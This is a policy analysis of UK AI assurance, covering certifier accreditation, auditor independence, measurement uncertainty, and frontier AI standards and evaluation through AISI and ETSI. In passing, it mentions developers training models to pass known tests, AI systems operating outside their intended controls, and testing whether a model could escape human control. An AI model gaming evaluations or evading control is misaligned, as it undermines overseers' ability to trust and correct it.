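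UKAS assesses the certifier, not the maker of the tool, against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, which BSI released in Britain in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. To avoid conflicts of interest, it bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, according to the text reproduced in NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board. UKAS also sends assessors to watch the certifier's auditors at work.

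The UKAS pilot attracted eight applications for its initial phase, according to UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update*. By September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing, another 12 were working on their applications, and UKAS was observing audits in the UK, the USA, China and India. BSI was the first to gain accreditation, which was announced on 17 November 2025. At least two more of the seven, ISOQAR and LRQA, have also gained accreditation. ISOQAR had done so by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist (2026). UKAS has since closed the pilot and made the assessments part of its normal operations.

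The pilot showed that UKAS could assess certifiers and that certifiers could meet its requirements. It was not designed to test whether certified companies build better AI. In a survey by BSI (2025), 26% of business leaders said that their organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, but this does not mean that those organisations were certified.

### The consortium and the Centre for AI Measurement

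The government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after promising it, and gave it an initial term of one year. BCS leads the consortium, and the other founding organisations are BSI, NPL, UKAS, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies how AI affects society. BSI and NPL are two of the Hub's three founders, but the Hub itself is not a member.

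The consortium's main tasks for the year are to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds that the code should cover independence and accountability, and that a professional register is a likely way to show who follows it. BCS has an interest in this outcome. It had campaigned for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and it welcomed the roadmap by pointing out that its own recommendations featured throughout.

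*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) describes a techUK advisory group that represents companies building, buying and deploying AI. Their advice on access to information should be practical, since auditors depend on their cooperation. But some of the companies will themselves be audited, and they may prefer to disclose less.

Commercial providers have acted before the consortium. PECB (2026), a training and certification company, announced that on 18 August it became the first body with UKAS accreditation to certify individuals who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditation partly fills the gap the government noted a year earlier, but only for work on management systems.

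The consortium also lost its sponsoring department within weeks. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* said that BCS was waiting for official confirmation of which department would be responsible for the consortium. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported that in September some of DSIT's former functions still had no permanent department, though the business department had kept part of AI policy, including growth and innovation. The consortium continued its work, and techUK's *One year on* described its code, skills framework and information map as under way.

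NPL's Centre for AI Measurement aims, among other things, to define exactly what an AI test measures, calculate the uncertainty in the result and make results comparable. The government announced the Centre in January 2026, and NPL describes it as a "cornerstone" of the government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. A notice on the procurement site Find a Tender shows a direct award to NPL, with a contract expected to run from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL set the Centre's official launch for 10 November 2026.

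The hospital's tool caught 80 of 100 cancers, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Even with an agreed standard, an auditor with a pass mark of 85% might fail the tool on one group of patients and pass it on the next. A good standard would need to specify how many patients to test and how to treat a borderline result.

In September 2026 NPL issued a call for evidence, open until 9 October, asking assurance firms, developers, buyers, researchers and regulators which gaps in testing mattered most to them and where public support would help. Crick (2026) explained in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that the answers would help decide which problems the Centre tackled first. NPL still needed to ask these basic questions almost five years after CDEI's roadmap, which suggests that the assurance market had grown faster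 than its methods had developed.

### Whether a voluntary market will raise quality

The argument for a voluntary market is that people who stand to lose money will demand good evidence. According to techUK, investors now ask for assurance during due diligence, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers are starting to put AI governance into contracts. A hospital that could face claims over missed cancers has good reason to insist on a relevant test. If enough buyers did so, lenient auditors would lose business. But techUK gives no figures for this demand, and at the Hub's 2026 summit just over half of the people at an assurance workshop named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps.

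The main objection is that the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. The company can often also decide what the audit covers and whether anyone else sees the result. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose business.

Good evidence for this problem comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid private auditors to report on their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in which researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment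 alone. The factories at least had a legal limit and a regulator, while most British companies that commission an AI audit have neither for the system being audited.

The British measures deal with part of this. The ban on consultancy stops a certifier from approving its own advice, UKAS can withdraw accreditation from a careless certifier, and a professional register could remove a dishonest auditor. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and all of these safeguards are optional. A company can buy a certificate from a body that UKAS has never assessed. BSI has warned of a "wild west" of such providers, which is a reasonable concern even though BSI profits from the distinction between accredited and unaccredited certifiers.

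BCS compares AI assurance to financial audit. The law requires larger companies to have their accounts audited, and a public regulator inspects the firms that audit the biggest ones. The 2025 roadmap for AI assurance does not require anyone to commission an audit, use an accredited firm or publish the result. A voluntary market is most likely to work where the buyer is powerful, would bear the cost of a failure and can demand the full report. It offers much less to a patient or rejected loan applicant, who did not choose the auditor and may never learn that an audit took place.

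## Where standards fit in the UK's work on frontier AI safety

A lender's scoring model and a hospital's skin cancer tool each have regulators who know the field. A large language model is harder to assign to one regulator, because the same model can draft a bank's letters, summarise a patient's notes and write software. In its 2023 white paper, the UK government called such systems foundation models, meaning general-purpose AI that a developer trains on vast quantities of data and others can adapt to many tasks. The government accepted that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product that relied on it.

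The government thought rules aimed at the developers of foundation models would be "premature" and gave assurance and technical standards an important role instead. It reasoned that a few companies supply these models and many more build products with them. A firm at the end of that chain does need some way to find out what the developer did, but the government named no standard for this purpose and did not mention the Hub in this part of the white paper. Its most concrete idea was to monitor how much computing power developers used to train their models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

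### From a taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The government soon began to handle frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, separately. The white paper mentions a new Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to build British capability. The taskforce turned to safety over the summer of 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the UK hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute tests advanced models and researches their risks. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or stop a release, so it relies on developers to cooperate.

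Ministers sought that cooperation through voluntary promises. They encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At the summit, several companies agreed to let governments evaluate their models (techUK, 2024). At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a policy on when a model's risks would become intolerable and how it would keep them below that point. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

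Four more companies joined later. All were supposed to publish safety policies by February 2025, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 that December. The early policies had a similar structure, with thresholds for capabilities such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep their promises while tolerating quite different risks.

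Successive governments considered binding rules. In February 2024 the Conservatives argued for imposing requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models if voluntary measures proved inadequate. Labour promised binding regulation in its election manifesto that summer, and in November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year, but he did not. After the 2025 Spending Review, the think tank Policy Connect still referred to "anticipated plans" for an AI bill. The commitment had become vaguer by October 2026, when the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary".

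In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias. Work on bias, one of the white paper's main examples of a problem that standards could help with, therefore stayed with the regulators and standards committees.

### How a test differs from a standard

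An AISI evaluation tests a particular model, often under an agreement with its developer and sometimes before release, whereas a standard is a published method that anyone can apply to any suitable model. Ministers can learn about a new danger from an evaluation within weeks, but a hospital cannot use it to compare two products that AISI has never examined.

The AI Security Institute has focused on models likely to match or surpass the state of the art. It argues that state evaluators can draw on national security information, which could hardly go into a public standard. Developers may also train their models to pass a test if they know what is in it. In 2024 techUK reported that the institute would keep its detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. The institute has since published some findings and released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. A similar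 compromise for a standard could be to publish the test procedure but keep the questions secret.

A laboratory that wanted to turn a test of an AI model's hacking ability into a standard would have to decide what the test measures. A model's ability to help a beginner attack a real hospital matters more than its ability to break into a simulated network, but it is much harder to test.

Other laboratories would then have to be able to repeat the test and get a similar result. If a model succeeds at each task in 10% of attempts, a laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 10%. One that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65%, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ if the attempts are independent. Both scores are correct, so the standard would have to fix the number of attempts, or at least require laboratories to report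 it, and do the same for the prompts, software tools and computing budget.

Even then the score would be uncertain. A small set of tasks makes it more subject to chance, as a small group of patients did for the skin cancer tool's results, and a more skilful tester might have got the model to perform better. Unskilful testing is the greater safety concern because it can make a dangerous model look harmless.

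Finally, somebody has to decide which score is too high. That depends on how much risk the public should bear and for what benefit, which better measurement cannot settle. The Seoul commitments left the decision to the companies. A standards committee could propose a limit, but an elected government would have a better claim to set one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes the metrology (measurement science) of AI safety as "still relatively immature" in its *Issue Brief*. NPL's Centre for AI Measurement is working on some of the same problems.

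### From a British security code to a European standard

Standards have moved faster in cyber security, where there was more established practice to write down. In May 2024 DSIT consulted on a draft code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which it already planned to take to an international standards body. It published the final code in January 2025. The European body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April, and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, around the turn of 2026. A European Standard has wider backing because national bodies such as BSI vote on it, whereas an ETSI committee can approve a specification itself.

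The code and the standard share 13 principles, which follow an AI system from design to disposal.

| Stage | What the principles cover |
|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness of threats, secure design, risk assessment, human responsibility |
| Development | Tracking assets, protecting infrastructure, securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, testing |
| Deployment | Informing users and other affected people |
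| Maintenance | Security updates, monitoring the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Secure disposal of data and models |

Each principle has more detailed provisions, some of them requirements and others recommendations, though British law does not make any of them compulsory. For example, a developer must test a model's security before releasing it, and should use independent testers. It must also publish digital fingerprints of the model components it shares, so that recipients can check they have the genuine version.

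The standard applies to AI systems generally, so a retailer's chatbot and a frontier model face the same baseline. It mainly aims to protect systems from attackers, who might steal a model or tamper with its training data. This matters for frontier safety because a developer cannot control a stolen model. But a model that is well protected from attackers could still give useful help to a bioterrorist.

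### A standard for testing language models

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 comes closer to AISI's own work. It covers how to assess the quality of generative AI systems that produce text from text prompts. The methods include benchmarking, in which testers score a system on a set of tasks, and red-teaming, in which they try to make it misbehave. The document was still in development in 2025.

TS stands for technical specification. Unlike the technical report on bias that the lender might use, a technical specification can contain requirements. ISO and IEC publish one when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full international standard is not yet possible, and both conditions seem to apply here.

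A good specification could solve much of the problem of the two laboratories reporting 10% and 65% by making them describe their tests in the same way. It is much less likely to set a pass mark that suits every use, because an error rate tolerable in a shop's chatbot could be dangerous in a medical one. Its scope is also narrower than frontier AI. Many of the most serious concerns are about agents that browse the web, run code and act over long periods, and testing a system's written answers covers only part of what those agents do.

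### The Hub's small part

The Hub has played little visible part in this work. No clear public evidence shows that its research or workshops changed the ETSI standard, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 or AISI's evaluations. Its 2026 summit brought standards officials and assurance specialists together, but this is not the same as drafting a standard for frontier models. BSI has a more direct role through its votes and committees, and it had that role before the Hub existed.

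This division of labour is understandable. The Hub was set up to help a large, scattered audience find standards, whereas few standards exist for frontier AI and the handful of frontier developers can talk to AISI directly. The drawback is that charities and small firms, which the Hub was also meant to bring into standards work, have no obvious equivalent route into AISI's technical discussions with the developers.

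### The turn towards standards in 2026

On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes him as saying that they should secure the transparency and access needed for safe development. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

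The G20 is a forum for governments and does not write technical standards. Its members could agree that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities without agreeing on how to run the tests, which would leave that difficult work to AISI and the standards bodies. American opposition would make even the general agreement hard to reach, and any agreement without the United States would exclude the government with the most influence over the leading developers.

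Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the technical side. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it sets out the practices it considers most urgent and says they "could later inform formal technical standards". It gives two reasons for acting now. Capabilities have outpaced several ways of managing risk, and some risks are appearing earlier, while developers are still building a model, so a test just before release would come too late for those risks. The institute said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. The next day, Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership, which includes work on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

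On 24 October, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and "developing technical standards to ensure risks are mitigated" (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Four days later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the Budget included the £120 million, along with £40 million for a new unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The Treasury did not give a separate figure for standards, so it is unclear how much of the £120 million will be spent on writing them.

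The new money is still a large sum. AISI had already received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Hub's pilot cost the government about £1.3 million. The two organisations do very different work, and testing frontier models is expensive, but even 2% of the new money, if spent on standards, would exceed the government's whole grant for the pilot.

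In his October speech, Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is awkward because Britain now has more than a hundred technical experts at AISI but no law requiring frontier developers to follow their advice. Narayan appealed to companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but the legal changes the government was exploring mostly concerned essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Those changes included the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

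### Whether standards can keep up

Sceptics doubt that consensus standards can work for a technology that moves this quickly. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, whereas AISI complained that progress in "recent months" had outpaced existing practices. A benchmark that a committee chose at the start of those three years could be useless by the end, because every leading model might get full marks.

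Standards can remain relevant as attacks change if they describe a process, such as testing a model's security before release. But the requirements that last longest tend to reveal the least about a particular model. A company can follow a sound process and still make a bad decision, so process standards cannot replace up-to-date tests of the kind AISI runs.

Some formats are also faster. The ETSI specification appeared 11 months after DSIT's consultation opened, and the full European Standard followed less than a year later. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because DSIT supplied a complete draft and security engineers already agreed on much of the content. A standard for measuring whether a model could escape human control would have neither advantage. It would probably make sense to standardise how tests are reported first, and leave the choice of tasks to a list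 that experts could update every few months.

Writing standards faster would not address the second complaint, that the companies under scrutiny will write the rules, since they employ many of the people who understand frontier models. It may even increase their influence, because a charity with one AI specialist will struggle to comment on a draft in six weeks. Still, a standards committee at least lets other people object, which makes it better in this respect than the Seoul policies, which each company wrote for itself.

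AISI could be a useful counterweight because it has tested the models itself and does not have to rely on the developers' accounts of how they behave. But it is not fully independent of the developers, because it needs their permission to examine unreleased models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Ros Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If it pushed for a demanding standard, some developers might be less willing to give it early access. A legal right of access would remove that problem, which is perhaps the best argument for legislation even if the standards themselves remain voluntary.

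Other governments may give frontier standards legal weight before Britain does. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards. If AISI's best practice becomes an international standard, an American company might have to explain how it uses that standard under California law but have no such duty in the UK.
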